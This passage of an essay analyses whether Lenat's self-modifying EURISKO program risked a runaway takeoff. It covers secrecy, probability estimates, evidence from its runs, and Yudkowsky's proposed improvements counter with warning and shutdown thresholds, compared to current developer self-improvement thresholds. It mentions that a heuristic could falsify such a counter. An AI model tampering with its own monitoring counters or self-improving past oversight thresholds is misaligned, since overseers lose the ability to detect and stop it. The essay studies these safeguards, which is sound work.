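The same debate also covered the physicist Leo Szilard, who wanted to keep a measurement of purified graphite secret during the development of the atomic bomb, while Enrico Fermi wanted to publish it. Graphite could have replaced the heavy water that Germany's nuclear programme relied on. Secrecy can therefore delay others, even if they would eventually make the same discovery. EURISKO's code stayed out of public view for about four decades, until programmers found it on old backup tapes.

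But this secrecy also made the risk harder to judge. One participant spent half an hour with Lenat's papers and could not work out what the main loop looked like. Others suspected that Lenat had done most of the work himself, or that the program had never worked as he said. Without the code, outsiders could not tell whether the program was dangerous or exaggerated. Lenat could have avoided much of this problem by letting a few trusted people examine the code without releasing it to everyone.

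A participant called rwallace argued that fear of AI was itself dangerous. In rwallace's view, humanity will eventually die out unless its technology improves, and better technology requires software that can help people manage complexity. Perhaps a young researcher would have gained a crucial insight from rebuilding EURISKO, but had now decided that it might blow up the world and was reconsidering a job in video games. Another participant split this argument into six claims and estimated the probability of each:

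| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Progress depends on breakthroughs in managing complexity | 0.5 |
| Strong recursive self-improvement is impossible | 0.9 |
| Human-level AI is neither possible nor dangerous in the near future | 0.9 |
| Someone working on it is crucial to those breakthroughs | 0.1 |
| Worries about safety put that person off | 0.01 |
| Science has only a short time in which to succeed | 0.05 |

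Multiplying these gives about 1 in 50,000. The numbers are guesses, and multiplying enough guesses can make almost anything look unlikely. The result is nearly seven times the three-in-a-million risk that Yudkowsky thought people were right to take seriously. Anyone who worries about EURISKO despite a tiny probability therefore cannot dismiss rwallace's worry just for being improbable. They have to compare the two risks, as the participant who made the estimate said.

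### How little one run can show

Lenat ran EURISKO and no takeoff followed. How much this shows depends on how likely a takeoff was under each view. The new odds between two views are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of what happened under one view divided by its probability under the other.

Suppose one person in 1981 put the risk of a takeoff at 1 in 1,000 and another put it at 1 in 100,000. The first gave an uneventful run a probability of 0.999, and the second gave it 0.99999. The likelihood ratio is about 0.999, so the run barely separates them. The table shows what happens to several views if an observer starts out undecided between each one and the 1-in-100,000 view:

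| Risk of takeoff on this view | Probability of no takeoff | Observer's confidence in this view afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 33.3% |
| 5% | 0.95 | 48.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.999 | 49.98% |

The run halves the odds of the first view and barely changes the odds of the last. Halving the odds of the 1-in-1,000 view would take about 700 independent runs without a takeoff. Repeated runs of the same program are not independent, because if its design cannot take off, every run will have the same result.

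EURISKO's failure to take off is therefore good evidence against the view that a takeoff was likely, but hardly any evidence against Yudkowsky, who called the risk tiny. Showing that he was wrong, or that Lenat was justified in running the program, requires an argument about how EURISKO worked.

### What people could know in 1981

Lenat knew how slow his computers were, but neither he nor anyone else knew how much computing power human-level thought requires. If Solomonoff's guess of $10 million for hardware equal to a human brain was roughly right, EURISKO would have had to use computing power much more efficiently than a brain does to reach human-level thought on its far cheaper hardware.

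The hit rates were more informative but mixed. AM's hit rate had collapsed, while EURISKO's had improved after Lenat broke its heuristics into smaller slots. In March 1981, Greiner expected EURISKO to begin improving itself soon. Someone who simply extrapolated the latest trend could have become more worried that year.

The H13 experiment, which Lenat described in 1982, suggests a better argument. Only two of the 39 heuristics from the second run were good. If EURISKO had learned to make only good ones, it would have found about 20 times as many in the same time. That was the most it could gain by wasting less effort, because a hit rate cannot go above 100%. To go further, it would have had to test heuristics much faster or find far more powerful ones. It had shown little sign of doing either, but this does not prove that it couldn't.

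EURISKO's attempts to rewrite its control code are another reason for confidence that it would not have taken off. They always caused bugs, although Lenat did not say how many attempts there were. If there were 100, all failures, the true success rate could still plausibly have been as high as 3%. A program could make progress at that rate by testing many changes, each on a copy of itself. EURISKO had no such procedure, so a person would have had to make repairs at many of the steps in a long series of improvements to the control code. This makes a takeoff in a few unattended days very hard to imagine.

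Lenat reported the control bugs in 1983 and may not have seen all of them by the summer of 1981. Still, someone who had studied the program closely by then could reasonably have called a takeoff extremely unlikely. In 1976, the case against a takeoff would have rested mostly on slow computers and AM's decline. These were enough to make a takeoff improbable, but Lenat had not yet seen how heuristics behave when they edit each other.

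An argument from principle would have been more convincing than any of this evidence. In 2009, rwallace argued that to check whether a new version of itself is better at self-improvement, a program must test whether that version can produce a better successor. That means testing the successor, then the successor's successor, and so on without end. Another participant replied that the program could test the new version on other difficult programming tasks whose solutions it could check. The Darwin Gödel Machine later tested its new versions in much the same way. The argument therefore could not have ruled out a takeoff in 1981.

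The reassuring facts also applied only to one program on the computers of its day. According to Yudkowsky, whether a hard takeoff is possible depends only on a system's computing power and how well it can rewrite its own code. A EURISKO rebuilt in 2009 would have had vastly more computing power, so the case for its safety would have had to rely more on its limited ability to rewrite its own code.

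### Alarms and thresholds

Lenat could have taken a cheap precaution even if he thought the risk negligible. Yudkowsky proposed an "improvements counter" for programs like EURISKO, which would count new heuristics, discoveries and successful adjustments. If a program normally made 1,000 improvements a day, these would be the limits:

1. At 10,000 improvements, it sends the programmers an early warning.
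2. At 50,000, it stops trying to improve itself.
3. At 51,000, it saves its work and shuts down.

In one version, the counter includes only unapproved improvements, so programmers who are watching can let the program continue. It checks the total after every improvement, since a fast program might change a great deal in an hour.

Such a counter would have been crude. At the rate of the first H13 run, EURISKO would have made about 12,600 heuristics in a day, enough to trigger an early warning, although nearly all of them would have been worthless. The counter could also have missed a few very large improvements, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, and a rule like H59 might have falsified the count unless the counter was in the protected layer. But a false alarm would have caused Lenat little trouble, and he would probably have wanted to know if the program had changed beyond recognition overnight.

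Developers in 2026 try to show before releasing a model that it falls below a threshold they have already defined. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one if it helps each of OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have helped as their assistant in 2024. It reaches the higher one if it can carry out AI research entirely by itself, or if it makes a new generation of models possible in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. To test a model, developers give it real research tasks, such as fixing faulty training code or reproducing a published result, and ask their own staff how much it helps them. If a model fails at the easier tasks, it almost certainly cannot do the whole job. Once it succeeds at them, this argument no longer works, and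 developers have to rely more on their staff's judgement and on measurements of research speed, like METR's at Anthropic. Those measurements can detect an acceleration only after it has begun, so they resemble Yudkowsky's counter more than the physicists' calculation about the atmosphere.
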